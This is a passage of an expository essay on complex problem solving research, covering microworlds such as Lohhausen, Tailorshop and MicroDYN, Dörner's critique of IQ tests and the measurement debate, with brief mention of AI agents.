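# Complex problem solving as a measure of intelligence in people and machines

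## Complex problems and the challenge to the IQ test

Complex problem solving (CPS) means finding out how a system of many linked, changing and partly hidden variables behaves, and steering it towards goals. Psychologists have studied it since the mid-1970s with computer simulations called microworlds. One of the simpler microworlds simulates a cold-storage depot. A student learns that the automatic control has broken down and that the food will spoil unless someone regulates the temperature by hand. The student has a control wheel and 100 chances to turn it.

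The depot's temperature follows two short equations that the student never sees. At each step, the depot warms by a tenth of the difference between the outdoor temperature and its own. The cooling unit counters this warming, but its strength depends on the gap between the wheel setting and the depot's temperature some steps earlier. So the unit keeps cooling a depot that is already cold enough, and responds too late when the depot warms. A student who corrects the wheel after every reading ends up reacting to these swings too late. In *Solving Complex Problems*, Funke describes an experiment in which 54 students controlled the depot and only about a fifth succeeded. Some noticed the delay and adjusted the wheel in advance. Several of the successful students could not state the rules they were using.

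Researchers disagree about what such a result means. Some consider success in a microworld a better measure of intelligence than an IQ test. Others think it reflects a separate ability, and still others think it reflects mostly reasoning and knowledge of the subject. The dispute now extends to machines because researchers give similar tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that take a series of actions and see the results.

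### What makes a problem complex

*Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) lists five features that complex problems typically have. Funke had earlier given an everyday example of each in *Komplexes Problemlösen* (2004). Dietrich Dörner, of the University of Bamberg, began the German research, and Joachim Funke, of Heidelberg, did much to formalise it. They had argued about the subject for forty years before writing the 2017 paper, their first together.

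Complexity, in the narrow sense, is the number of variables involved. A printer is more complex than a ballpoint pen because it has far more parts. The number alone is a poor guide, so the list also includes connectivity, the extent to which the variables affect one another. A printer with 100 parts has more connections than a jigsaw with 100 pieces, and a system of 50 variables that all affect each other is harder to grasp than one with 100 unconnected variables. Dynamics means that the situation changes over time. As the climate warms, the sea rises slowly, with little effect at first on Western countries, while the flat islands of Micronesia face flooding. Many systems also change even if nobody touches them.

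Intransparency means that some variables, values or links are hidden from the person who has to act. The officer in charge of a disaster response, for example, must decide quickly without knowing everything about conditions on the ground. Polytely, from the Greek for "many goals", means that a problem has several goals that may conflict. A health reform, for example, should save money without charging poor patients so much that they go without necessary treatment.

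Each feature of a complex problem requires something different from the solver. When many variables are linked, people have to reduce the information and consider side effects. They also have to predict what a changing system will do, search systematically for information about a hidden one, and set priorities when goals conflict.

Funke observes that two features on the list, hidden information and multiple goals, can also occur in simple tasks, and treats connectivity and dynamics as the characteristic pair for complex problems. Stadler (2025), in *Die vier Wellen der psychometrischen Forschung zu komplexen Problemen*, keeps only dynamics. Stadler's example is the matrix item, a grid of figures with one empty cell, which the test-taker fills by working out the rules behind the other figures. The figures are linked, the rules are hidden until the test-taker thinks of them, and an item with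 several symbols could even count as having several goals. But the grid never changes, whatever the test-taker does. If Stadler is right, anything a microworld adds to a conventional test must come from how the test-taker handles change, and a microworld in which little changes by itself would add little.

### A matchstick puzzle, a matrix and a microworld

Dörner and Funke call a problem well-defined when the goal and the permitted means are both clear. Their example is a puzzle in which moving one matchstick corrects the false equation IV = III + III to VI = III + III. They contrast it with the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, in which the goal itself is in dispute and even an agreement on two states would leave many issues open. They call ill-defined problems of this kind complex.

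That conflates a problem's complexity with how ill-defined it is, though a problem can have either property without the other. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) give filling out a tax return as an example of a well-defined problem that is fairly complex, and writing a personal essay for a college application as an example of an ill-defined problem that is relatively simple. The cold-storage depot has a goal as clear as the matchstick puzzle's, and is difficult almost entirely because of the delay.

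An IQ test differs from any of these because no single item matters much. It combines results from many short tasks, such as matrices, number series and word meanings, into a score that compares a person with others of the same age, with 100 as the average. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven developed in 1936, consists only of matrices. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this a common factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Reasoning, the ability to find and apply rules in new material, is close to what many of them call fluid intelligence, and matrices are a standard way to measure it.

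The debate over microworlds and IQ tests depends on two statistical concepts, correlation and reliability. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two scores go together. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. At 0.5, one score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, since the share is the square of the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement error, and it limits how high a correlation can be. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, as is usually assumed, the expected maximum is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.81 should therefore correlate at no more than about 0.63, even if they measure exactly the same ability. This means a low correlation can occur because two tests measure different things or because one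 of them is unreliable.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Evidence of validity can come from a test's content, if the tasks require the ability in question, or from how well its scores predict outcomes such as school grades or success at work. A test has incremental validity if it improves a prediction that already takes other tests into account.

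In the early 1980s Dörner and other German psychologists compared the content of IQ tests and microworlds, demand by demand. Funke sets out the comparison in this way:

| Demand on the person | IQ test | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and deriving subgoals | no | yes |
| Kind of goal | single | several |
| Choosing actions to reach goals | no | yes |
| Actively searching for relevant information | no | yes |
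| Using existing knowledge | no | yes |
| Analysing variables and their relations | yes | yes |
| Finding rules that describe changes | yes | yes |

The row on existing knowledge is too sweeping, since many IQ tests include vocabulary and general knowledge. It fits a matrix test better than a whole battery. The last two rows matter because, if both kinds of task require people to analyse variables and find rules, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other, unless the tasks' other demands affect performance much more.

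### Where the research came from

For decades psychologists had studied problem solving with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves disks one at a time between three pegs. Funke and Frensch (1995) explain in *Complex problem solving research in North America and Europe* that psychologists used such puzzles because they have a clear best solution, take little time and let the experimenter follow every step. These psychologists assumed that people use the same mental processes to solve real problems.

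Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague carried this confidence furthest with the General Problem Solver, a computer program they wrote in the late 1950s. They meant it to solve any problem that could be expressed in well-formed formulas. It turned out to be what Dörner and Funke call a "special problem solver", able to deal only with well-defined problems in a closed space. Gonzalez (2025) likewise argues in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making* that the general approach suited fairly simple problems, whereas real ones do not translate easily into mathematics.

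North American researchers responded by studying expertise in one field at a time, such as chess, physics or writing, and largely gave up the search for a general theory. European researchers kept studying novices and built simulations for them. In Britain, Donald Broadbent used small systems with known equations to separate the knowledge people can state from the knowledge they can only act on. Dörner wanted to study how thinking, motivation and social behaviour work together when people face a situation they don't know how to handle. His group built simulations as large as Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables.

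Events outside psychology also pushed research in this direction. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, a report based on a computer model of population, industry and natural resources. The oil crisis came soon after. Stadler calls the report the spark for the whole line of research. Funke also thinks the timing was no accident, since people in the West had begun to see that unchecked growth could go well only for a while. Dörner titled a 1975 article "How people wanted to improve a world". If governments had to manage systems in which every measure has remote and delayed effects, it was worth knowing how well people could do it, and experiments with disks and pegs could not show this. Later critics of Dörner's conclusions accept this account of his purpose. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior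 Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) describes the original aim as bringing the mental demands of complex real-life problems into the laboratory.

### Dörner's charge and "operative intelligence"

Dörner began to criticize IQ tests after he and his colleagues found that "test intelligence", the ability reflected in IQ scores, was a poor predictor of how people solve problems in everyday situations. He thought this was because the problems in IQ tests don't change while people work on them, have only one goal each, and don't require people to search for the relevant facts.

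Stadler criticizes IQ tests using psychologists' own definitions of intelligence. A panel of the American Psychological Association wrote in 1996 that intelligence includes adapting effectively to the environment and learning from experience. Stadler doubts that anyone needs to adapt to an environment to solve a matrix, or to learn from experience to complete a number series. One could make the same point with "Mainstream science on intelligence", a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, which described intelligence as a broad capability for making sense of one's surroundings and "figuring out" what to do. Funke (2022) says in *Was ist Intelligenz?* that this description covers thinking, planning, problem solving, learning and understanding, which is nearly everything that cognitive researchers class as a higher process.

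This is a strong argument about content, but content is only one kind of evidence for validity. A test need not resemble the ability it measures, just as a blood test does not resemble the disease it detects. Stadler grants that conventional intelligence tests predict realistic problem solving very well, and concludes that all problem solving, static or complex, involves reasoning. Besides the mismatch between definitions and test items, Dörner's charge therefore needs evidence that people with similar IQ scores differ, in some stable way, in how they handle a complex system.

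In 1986, Dörner proposed the name "operative intelligence" for what those people would differ in. Funke (1987), in *Experimentelle Analyse des Umgangs mit computersimulierten dynamischen Systemen*, notes that Dörner did not define it but named some necessary parts. One is circumspection, the anticipation of side effects and remote effects. Another is the capacity to steer one's own thinking, together with a stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for doing so. Dörner also mentioned "wisdom", which makes the list harder to turn into a test. On this view, IQ tests measure how fast and how accurately a person carries out elementary mental operations. Intelligent action requires both speed and accuracy, but also the strategic ability to decide when to use which operation, so a quick and accurate student at the depot might still turn the wheel too soon.

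### Two definitions, 1995 and 2017

Peter Frensch and Funke wrote the field's standard definition in 1995. They say CPS occurs when someone must overcome barriers between a present state and a desired one through several steps of thought or action. The present state, the goal and the barriers are all complex, change during the attempt, and are intransparent, meaning that the solver does not know their exact properties at the start. The solver uses knowledge and emotional, personal and social abilities as well as cognitive ones.

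Funke and Frensch call this a "gap" definition. Whether a task is a problem depends on the distance between the task and a particular solver, so the same task may be a problem for a beginner and routine for an expert. They add that CPS need not end in a solution. A participant may bring a simulated town closer to its goals and still be far from the best possible result, which is unknown for many simulations.

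In 2017, Dörner and Funke replaced the formal language with a working definition that focuses more on the solver. It defines complex problem solving as the self-regulated psychological processes and activities that people need in dynamic environments to reach ill-defined goals that they cannot reach by routine. They expect creative combinations of knowledge and a broad set of strategies, with solutions that are "more bricolage than perfect", put together from whatever is at hand. Emotion and motivation play a part, especially when the stakes are high, and such problems usually require a good deal of knowledge and the collaboration of several people.

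The change affects which tests count as measures of complex problem solving. A programmer can build most of what the 1995 definition requires into an artificial setting with a handful of variables, and test developers did so, notably with MicroDYN, a set of small systems that a participant explores and steers within minutes. Dörner and Funke want to exclude such tests because a participant can master them with one strategy, varying one thing at a time (VOTAT), which means changing a single input while holding the others fixed to see its effect. They find it hard to imagine a business manager solving problems that way, and they propose classifying a problem as simple if VOTAT helps to solve it.

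The newer definition is closer to what worried Dörner in the 1970s, but it is much looser. Because it has an "often" in one clause and a "usually" in another, two researchers could apply it to the same simulation and disagree about whether it counts. The field's standard experiment, in which one student works alone on an unfamiliar subject with little at stake, also fits the definition poorly. The small systems fail it most clearly, but the larger microworlds do not fully meet it either.

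### What intelligence is, a separate ability, or an activity

Much of the confusion over microworlds and IQ comes from running together three claims which need different support.

The boldest claim is that intelligence is complex problem solving. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers this alongside five other definitions, including performance on IQ tests and the optimisation of rewards, in search of one that fits both people and AI agents. (Chen uses "AI agent" more narrowly than most, for systems that combine several modules to match human movement as well as human thought.) Chen prefers a definition that starts from the ability to predict. Dörner did not make the claim either, and according to Funke he saw that operative intelligence was not a new concept of intelligence. The claim is a proposal about how to use a word, so no experiment could refute it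 outright. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether such proposals are satisfactory, for example exact and scientifically fruitful, rather than whether they are true.

A more modest and testable claim is that success in microworlds depends on an ability distinct from what IQ tests measure. Operative intelligence was supposed to be such an ability. Early studies found no correlation between IQ and success, which some researchers took as a sign of a new form of intelligence. Funke objects that unreliable scores, or participants who differ too little in IQ, would produce the same result. Psychologists who offer tests made of small systems as something "beyond IQ" hold a version of the claim today. Stadler holds a narrower version, in which success depends mostly on reasoning and only the handling of dynamics requires its own strategies. The psychologists Heinz-Martin Süß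 and Oliver Wilhelm dispute the claim. A distinct ability should affect performance in more than one microworld, but according to Stadler, Süß found that performances in different microworlds were barely correlated once he controlled for processing capacity and prior knowledge. Wilhelm concluded that there is no separate ability to measure.

Dörner and Funke take neither side of that dispute. They describe CPS as a "multi-dimensional bundle of competencies", an activity that psychologists can study rather than a single trait that a person has more or less of. They liken the bundle to intelligence and say that it goes beyond IQ, but they deny that their simulations are, "in fact, complex intelligence tests", because the final result leaves out too much. A person's detours and errors may reveal more about their problem solving than the state in which they leave the system. Schoppek and Fischer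 (2015) ask in *Complex problem solving* whether CPS is a "single ability" or a "complex phenomenon", and connect the recent attention to measurement with the constraints of large school assessments such as PISA, the international comparison of fifteen-year-olds. Gonzalez makes a related distinction between CPS research and the study of dynamic decision making, which uses the same kind of simulation. The leading theory of dynamic decision making is a precise computational account of how people choose based on past experience. Dörner's theory of CPS also covers motivation and emotion, but Gonzalez finds it too imprecise to turn into an algorithm.

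Dörner is thus associated with two views of complex problem solving, some thirty years apart, one treating it as a separate ability and the other as a many-sided activity. The views are compatible up to a point, since a bundle of competencies could include strategic skills that IQ tests miss. But anyone who claims a separate ability has to show that people keep roughly the same rank order from one microworld to the next, and that their scores have incremental validity over IQ. The activity view gives no reason to expect a consistent rank order, because a person may be excellent at gathering information but cope badly with the first setback. Weak correlations between microworlds are therefore evidence against a separate ability, but are roughly what one would expect of a many-sided activity. This makes the activity view hard to refute, and of little use to anyone who wants a single number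 for comparing two people, or a person with an AI agent.

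## Running a simulated town or factory: Lohhausen and Tailorshop

Dörner's claim that IQ tests miss something important rests largely on one experiment, in which 48 students each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a town called Lohhausen. Lohhausen is the best-known lifelike microworld, a simulation with a realistic setting in which everyday knowledge can help or mislead. In another, Tailorshop, participants run a small shirt factory month by month, in a model with about 20 variables. Much of what psychologists say about how people fail in complex situations comes from these two and a few similar simulations set in the Sahel, burning forests and a chocolate company.

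### Ten years as mayor

Each student, acting as mayor, came for eight two-hour sessions. They were told to look after the town's prosperity in the short and long term, but had to decide for themselves what prosperity meant. The briefing described problems large and small, including high youth unemployment, poor transport links to the surrounding area and a swimming pool that needed new tiles (Dörner, 1983, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*). The students asked questions, thought aloud and announced their decisions, which the researchers entered into the computer. They had no menu of options to choose from. Dörner's group taped the sessions and later counted what people had asked, considered and decided. According to Funke, this produced about 100,000 data points per person.

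The researchers combined objective and subjective measures of how well each student had governed into a single score, and compared the 12 highest-scoring students with the 12 lowest. Under the low-scoring mayors, industry earned less, the town had less money, and population and employment developed worse. Even the high-scoring mayors had not mastered the town, since the experimenters, who knew the system, achieved better values on some variables.

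The students also took two intelligence tests, an advanced version of Raven's matrices and Cattell's Culture Fair Intelligence Test. Neither correlated substantially with the quality score. Prior knowledge did not predict success, and according to Dörner it made no difference whether someone had studied a science or one of the humanities. Self-confidence correlated strongly and positively with success, as did the experimenters' spontaneous impression that a student was intelligent. Perhaps the experimenters noticed a kind of intelligence that the tests missed, or perhaps they thought a student more intelligent because the student's town was doing well.

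More than thirty years later, Dörner and Funke summed up the findings by saying that IQ did not predict performance, but two other abilities did: staying calm in a challenging situation, and switching easily between analytic and more holistic thinking. An analytic mayor might go through the accounts of the town's watch factory line by line, while a holistic one would ask how the factory, the housing shortage and the mood of the town affect one another. "Predict" is a strong word for associations found within one group of students. Calm may result from success as easily as cause it, since a mayor whose town is thriving has less reason to lose composure. The researchers also varied the students' training, so the 48 did not all govern under the same conditions.

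The recordings are more informative than the score. Some mayors began by working out what they wanted. Dörner takes a comparative goal, such as making a town "more liveable", as a sign that people don't yet know exactly what they want. Mayors who skipped this step worked like a repair service, attending to the most conspicuous grievance and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one turned up. Dörner checked this by correlating how each group divided its decisions among policy areas from one session to the next. The correlations were fairly high among the good mayors and low among the poor ones, who kept shifting their focus.

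At the start both groups asked questions in much the same way. Later the good mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and they tended to repeat the answers. On hearing that 353 school-leavers had no apprenticeship, for example, a good mayor would repeat the figure in a full sentence. Good mayors also stayed with a topic for longer, returned to it after a detour, and occasionally stopped to examine how they were working. They made more decisions, both in total and for each aim. To end the housing shortage, a good mayor would arrange the finance as well as the building work, while a bad one tended to take a single measure.

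Dörner deliberately compared the top 12 and bottom 12 of the 48 participants, because extreme groups give a vivid picture of the range of behaviour. This leaves out half of the participants and makes differences look larger than they would across all 48. Comparing a great many features of behaviour will also turn up a few that separate any two groups of 12 by chance.

### Three months in a shirt factory

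The manager of Tailorshop has a narrower job. *When Less Is Less* (Funke, Fischer and Holt, 2017) lists what the participant can set: how many machines and how much material to buy, how many workers to hire, wages, the price of a shirt, the advertising budget and several other things. The program uses these decisions and the current state of the factory to calculate the month's demand, production and sales, and from those the stock, the bank balance and the value of the company. Participants usually explore the factory for six simulated months, then try to make the company worth as much as possible in a second run of twelve months. Unless the experimenter gives them a diagram, they have to work out how the variables affect one another, and some effects are delayed.

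A simplified example with invented figures shows how a plausible decision can go wrong. Suppose a factory makes 400 shirts a month at a total cost of 18,000 and sells them all for 50 each, gaining 2,000. To earn more, the manager raises the price to 60. Each increase of 1 reduces demand by 12 shirts, so demand falls to 280. The factory still makes 400 shirts because the manager has changed only the price. It takes in 16,800, spends 18,000, and ends the month with 1,200 less cash and 120 unsold shirts.

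Faced with a loss and a full storeroom, the manager cuts the price to 40, though a shirt costs 45 to make. At first this seems to work. Customers buy the month's output and all the leftovers, and cash rises by 2,800, more than in the month before the trouble began. A month later there are no leftovers to sell, and the factory loses 5 on every shirt.

| Month | Price | Demand | Shirts made | Shirts sold | Left in stock | Change in cash |
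|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | +2,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 280 | 400 | 280 | 120 | −1,200 |
| 2 | 40 | 520 | 400 | 520 | 0 | +2,800 |
| 3 | 40 | 520 | 400 | 400 | 0 | −2,000 |

The manager loses 400 over the three months, but would have gained 6,000 by leaving the price alone. Both decisions were understandable. The price rise overlooked an effect on demand, and the price cut looked good because the cash figure for month 2 combined the effect of the new price with the benefit of stock already paid for in month 1. Funke describes the same trap in the actual Tailorshop, where a manager who sells more shirts at a negative margin inevitably loses money, even though selling more is part of the job.

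In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) report a very similar case from Choco Fine, a simulated chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables. One team noticed that its bitter chocolate was selling very well, concluded that customers would pay more for it, and raised the price. The team then earned less than before, because the low price had been one of the main reasons for the sales.

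Knowledge of real business helps only to some extent. Funke lists several sensible assumptions that are false in Tailorshop: that buying a lot of material drives up its price, that shirts sell better in some seasons than in others, and that a manager can't raise or lower wages at will. A participant who understands shops well may therefore fail, and a high score may mainly mean that the participant and the programmer imagine a shirt factory in the same way.

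### How people go wrong

Dörner and his colleagues have collected mistakes of this kind for decades. Dörner and Güss list 24, sorted by the steps of solving a problem, from noticing it to reviewing the outcome. They used the microworlds Moro and Winfire as well as Choco Fine. In Moro, the participant spends 20 simulated years as an aid worker with a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads on the edge of the Sahara. In Winfire, the participant commands fire engines and helicopters for about 15 minutes while fires break out in unknown places. Dörner and Funke cite a list of seven failings, which begins with acting directly on the latest feedback.

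The psychologist Berndt Brehmer showed how harmful that habit is with his own firefighting simulation. Funke reports that having many weak units or a few strong ones with the same total strength made little or no difference, but even a minimal delay in feedback had disastrous effects. Brehmer concluded that people had no model to predict the fire and simply responded to what they saw.

The latest figure can also mislead when it barely changes. One Moro team sprayed insecticide against the tsetse fly, which endangers the tribe's cattle. The fly count went from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year, so the team gave up spraying as useless. But the spraying had been holding the flies in check, and once it stopped their numbers rose, with catastrophic results for the herd.

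Side effects ruined other teams that had seemed to be doing well. The Moro briefing mentions a shortage of water and a growing number of flies, and one team immediately responded with deep wells and insecticide. The cattle multiplied, ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation beyond recovery. Another team reasoned that 1,000 cattle would be plenty, because the tribe slaughtered 150 cows a year and a herd grew by 25% a year. It sold the rest and at first had excellent revenues. But young cattle don't breed, sleeping sickness kills some of the herd, and a growing tribe eats more. The tribe needed about 2,800 cattle, and the team had to spend heavily to buy them back.

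Experience seems to help with this only up to a point. Dörner's colleague Reither gave a similar simulation of an African region to 12 aid workers with six to eight years in the field and to 12 people about to leave for their first posting. They worked in groups of three, so the study compared four experienced teams with four new ones. The newcomers thought more in single chains of cause and effect, although the situation required them to consider many interacting causes, and they switched topics more often. The experienced teams kept acting whatever happened, which Funke calls "blind coping". Neither group could stabilise the size of the population.

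Dörner called jumping between topics "thematic vagabonding". The opposite is to pick one manageable detail and stay with it. Dörner and Güss watched groups that had three hours to manage 24 simulated months of Moro and spent the first 90 minutes gathering information before they decided anything. A Winfire participant decided to deal with one fire first and sent trucks and helicopters to it while two other fires spread towards the towns.

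The catalogue of errors is a rich and believable description of what can go wrong, but it is less useful as a guide to what a person should have done. It includes planning too much or too little and collecting too much or too little information, and the right amount is often clear only afterwards. Dörner and Güss compare their method to an ethnographer's, and say they did not measure how often each error occurs or whether managers make different errors from students. They trace most of the errors to a wish to protect one's feeling of competence. A team can protect that feeling by collecting data for 90 minutes, which avoids the risk of failure, or by drilling wells at once, so that it is at least doing something. Because the wish explains both errors equally well, it can't be used to predict which one a team will make.

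### The emergency reaction

In 1983 Dörner had a more exact explanation of some of these errors. People usually have several intentions at once, and only one can steer their actions at any moment. Dörner assumed that each intention exerts a "selection pressure" and that the strongest wins. For an intention with importance *w* and deadline *T*, the pressure at time *t* is the smaller of two values:

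*w* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *T*))) and *w* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*T* − *t*)))

The pressure therefore rises in an S-shaped curve as the deadline approaches and falls after it. The numbers *a* and *b* set how steep the curve is, and they depend on how effective the person expects to be, which Dörner calls *ef*. While the work goes well, the pressure stays high until the job is done. Failure lowers it, and then another intention may take over. When Dörner's group ran this model on a computer with high and stable values of *ef*, it worked steadily through its tasks. With low values, it jumped from task to task (vagabonding) or got stuck in unimportant details (burrowing). Dörner took self-confidence to be the everyday equivalent of *ef*, which fits the correlation in Lohhausen.

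On this theory, feeling helpless triggers the emergency reaction. People think ahead less and take the first option that looks usable. They stop coordinating their measures and fall back on what they already know, even when experience contradicts it. They also become readier to attack, flee or give up, which are responses that fit any situation. Dörner's formula for the frequency of the reaction is 1 − *ef*, where *ef* is the person's estimate of the chance of success. Someone who puts that chance at 0.9 should seldom show the reaction, and someone who puts it at 0.2 should show it often. People tend to attack while their chances still look fair, and are more likely to flee or give up as their hopes shrink.

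Dörner had seen all of this in his participants. When a factory's output fell, some threatened the workers with execution for "sabotage", and others dismissed them in large numbers as a punishment. Some developed headaches, overslept or forgot their appointments, and some suddenly became interested in discussing the purpose of the experiment. Dörner regarded the reaction as a relic, because fast, habitual action makes sense against a sabre-toothed tiger but not when the signs of danger arrive by telex. Dörner and Funke still count the emergency reaction among the phenomena that any theory of CPS has to explain. They later wrote that people under this pressure reflect less on themselves, take more risks, break more rules, and form sweeping hypotheses that they seldom test.

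Participants who did poorly showed significantly more aggression and flight than those who did well. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because people whose town is collapsing have more reason to be angry. Dörner thought the computer model's output looked like a person's, but left open whether the model could predict what a particular person would do.

### Emotion put to the test

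Experiments that change the emotional setting but keep the system the same are better evidence. Hesse, Spies and Lüer asked students to run the health authority of a small town during an epidemic, using seven kinds of intervention. One group faced influenza and the other smallpox, but the equations behind the two epidemics were identical. Funke reports that the smallpox group, who presumably felt more distress, worked harder, recognised effective measures more readily and got better results.

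So distress by itself does not make people think worse, and in this case it seems to have improved their thinking. The result does not refute Dörner, who argued that helplessness rather than fear triggers poor thinking. A student can take smallpox very seriously while still expecting to contain it.

Other researchers have tried to improve performance directly. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, Güss and colleagues interrupted participants in a firefighting microworld to ask what they understood well, what they did not, and what they would do differently when they resumed. These participants then did better than both people who had no such help and people who spent the break on an unrelated task, so rest alone can't explain the gain. When Güss and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud without these questions, they heard few such reflections. This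 agrees with Dörner's observation that unsuccessful mayors rarely examined their own approach, and the experiment adds evidence that doing so helps. Dörner and Funke mention a study that tried to improve performance through feelings instead. It tested "motto goals", which people phrase to arouse positive feelings and which should be especially helpful in complex situations, but found no effect.

### Differences between countries

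Dörner and Funke also cite a comparison of Brazilian and German participants. The Brazilians tended to accept the problem as the briefing described it and were more optimistic about what their efforts would achieve. The Germans asked more about the background and took a more active approach. Dörner and Funke conclude that context and background knowledge influence how people tackle complex problems to a degree not seen in tasks that need little knowledge.

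Dörner and Güss drew on a much larger sample of 535 students, who each played the firefighting simulation Winfire alone: 97 from Brazil, 104 from Germany, 97 from India, 104 from the Philippines and 133 from the United States. The national groups were comparable in gender and field of study. Another 58 German and 56 American students ran Moro, and 75 German and Austrian managers used Moro or Choco Fine in training courses. Dörner and Güss wanted this variety to find as many kinds of error as possible, but they give no error rates by country.

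A realistic setting can influence decisions in ways unrelated to ability, as one of Dörner and Güss's cases shows. A Winfire participant from abroad read that the mayor lived in one of the three towns, remarked that the mayor did nothing for the people, and let the mayor's house burn. The whole town burned down, and the fire spread to the forest. Dörner and Güss attributed the decision to political opinions or experiences. It was an error because the task was to save the forest and the people, but it is hard to call it a failure to understand the system. The national differences also complicate the use of lifelike microworlds as tests. If people in two countries interpret the same briefing differently, a gap between their scores need not reflect a gap in ability.

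### What a few dozen people with one run each can show

Dörner knew that Lohhausen was an unusual experiment and defended it. He argued that the mind is a system of interacting processes, and that isolating two or three of them in a laboratory reveals little about how they normally work together. In his view, psychologists should first collect "beetles and butterflies", meaning exact descriptions of what people do. Forty-eight participants are plenty for that. A single mayor who responds to falling output with threats shows that an educated adult can react this way in a game, which a matchstick puzzle would not have revealed.

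Lifelike microworlds can also reveal differences between groups, provided the groups are otherwise alike. Wiebke Putz-Osterloh, who introduced Tailorshop, compared seven professors of business and economics with 30 students on Tailorshop and Moro. In Tailorshop, the professors had better results, better strategies and more knowledge of the system. In Moro, where their subject was of no special use, they still had better strategies. They made better use of information than the students did, without gathering more of it. Funke objects that the professors were in their forties and the students 22 on average, so general life experience might explain the difference. Putz-Osterloh and a colleague then compared 24 economics students with 28 other students of similar age and test intelligence. The economics students again differed from the others in both microworlds, and the differences stemmed from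 how systematically people varied their decisions. This comparison is more convincing, although economics students are hardly experts.

Lohhausen was too small a study to establish that IQ is unrelated to success as mayor. With 48 people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.28, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 little more than half the time. Funke's two objections, that the scores were unreliable and the range of IQs too narrow, weaken the claim further. The study is therefore evidence against a very close link between IQ and success as mayor, but it can't distinguish a modest link from none. When Funke reviewed the field some years later, nobody had repeated the study. Researchers had preferred to build new microworlds, and because nearly every study used a different system, they could neither compare results nor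 tell which feature of a system was responsible for them.

Testing each person on a single run is an even more basic limit. A student who governs well once may have a lasting ability, or may have made a lucky decision in the first year that kept the town solvent for the other nine. Only another run or another town could show which. Tailorshop's twelve months do not solve this problem, because each month's result depends on the others. In an extreme example from Funke and colleagues, a manager could in principle set up the factory perfectly in the first month, do nothing afterwards, and still get a perfect score every month. Researchers can't easily correct for this dependence because it varies with what the participant does.

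One run also leaves little time to learn. Pilots and the operators of technical plants train at length before anyone judges how they handle a complex system, whereas Lohhausen's mayors had never governed anything and ran the town only once. The experiment may have measured how people cope with an unfamiliar system without training, which is an interesting skill but a narrower one than handling complex systems intelligently. Dörner ended the 1983 lecture by asking whether anyone could derive a test from this research, and said he did not know.

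## Exploring and steering small systems: MicroDYN and its relatives

Greiff and Funke (2009) gave a practical answer to Dörner's question about a test. In *Measuring Complex Problem Solving*, they introduced MicroDYN, in which a participant works through 10 to 12 unrelated small systems in about an hour. They objected to the "one-item-testing" of the older microworlds, where a whole run as mayor of Lohhausen, for example, amounts to a single question. Asking several questions about the town afterwards doesn't help much, because every answer depends on how well the person got to know that one town.

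Greiff, Fischer and colleagues, in *Assessing complex problem-solving skills with multiple complex systems*, add that a single task has one fixed difficulty and that random errors can strongly affect its score. A dozen small systems can range from easy to hard, and a lucky guess on one has little effect on the total score. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke (2012), in *Dynamic Problem Solving*, argue that results are hard to compare across studies because earlier tests were not constructed systematically.

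Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, had already proposed solving this by deriving every system from the same mathematical form. The researcher then understands the system completely, can work out the best strategy, and can give the same equations a new cover story to see what difference the story makes. Funke likened this to Hermann Ebbinghaus's studies of memory, which used lists of meaningless syllables. Dörner's work was closer to that of Frederic Bartlett, who had people remember stories and accepted less exact measurement to make the task more realistic.

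### One equation for every item

All MicroDYN items follow the same general equation:

next state = *A* × state + *B* × inputs

The state is the list of current values of the outputs, the variables the participant wants to influence but can't set directly. The participant sets the inputs, usually with sliders. *A* and *B* are matrices, or tables of weights. Each number in *B* is the effect of one input on one output. Each number in *A* is the effect of one output on the next value of itself or another output. If an output's weight on itself is 1, its value stays the same until something else changes it. A positive weight below 1 makes the value shrink from round to round, and a weight above 1 makes it grow, as a colony of bacteria does. These effects of outputs on themselves are the system's own dynamics. The other numbers in *A* are side effects, the effects of one output on another.

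A small example has two outputs, *x* and *y*, and three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*:

*x*′ = *x* + 2*a*

*y*′ = 0.9*y* + 3*b*

The prime marks the value in the next round. *A* contains a 1 for the effect of *x* on itself, a 0.9 for the effect of *y* on itself, and two zeros, because neither output affects the other. *B* contains a 2 for the effect of *a* on *x*, a 3 for the effect of *b* on *y*, and zeros everywhere else. Input *c* has no effect, but the participant doesn't know that.

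Students see a short story instead of the equations. One item from *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* (Wu and Molnár, 2022), which was given to Hungarian students, describes a sick cat that turns up at the front door. The student tries to cure it with two kinds of cat food by moving sliders, clicking a button to apply the change, and watching the outputs. The screen keeps a record of earlier rounds, and another button resets everything to its starting values. Within three minutes, the student has to draw arrows on a diagram from each input to the outputs it affects.

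### Finding the links in five rounds

Suppose the example starts at *x* = 10 and *y* = 20. The participant first leaves all three inputs at zero, then tries each input alone (the VOTAT strategy), resetting the system after every round.

| Inputs | *x* afterwards | *y* afterwards | Difference from the zero round |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 0 | 10 | 18 | |
| *a* = 1 | 12 | 18 | *x* is 2 higher |
| *b* = 1 | 10 | 21 | *y* is 3 higher |
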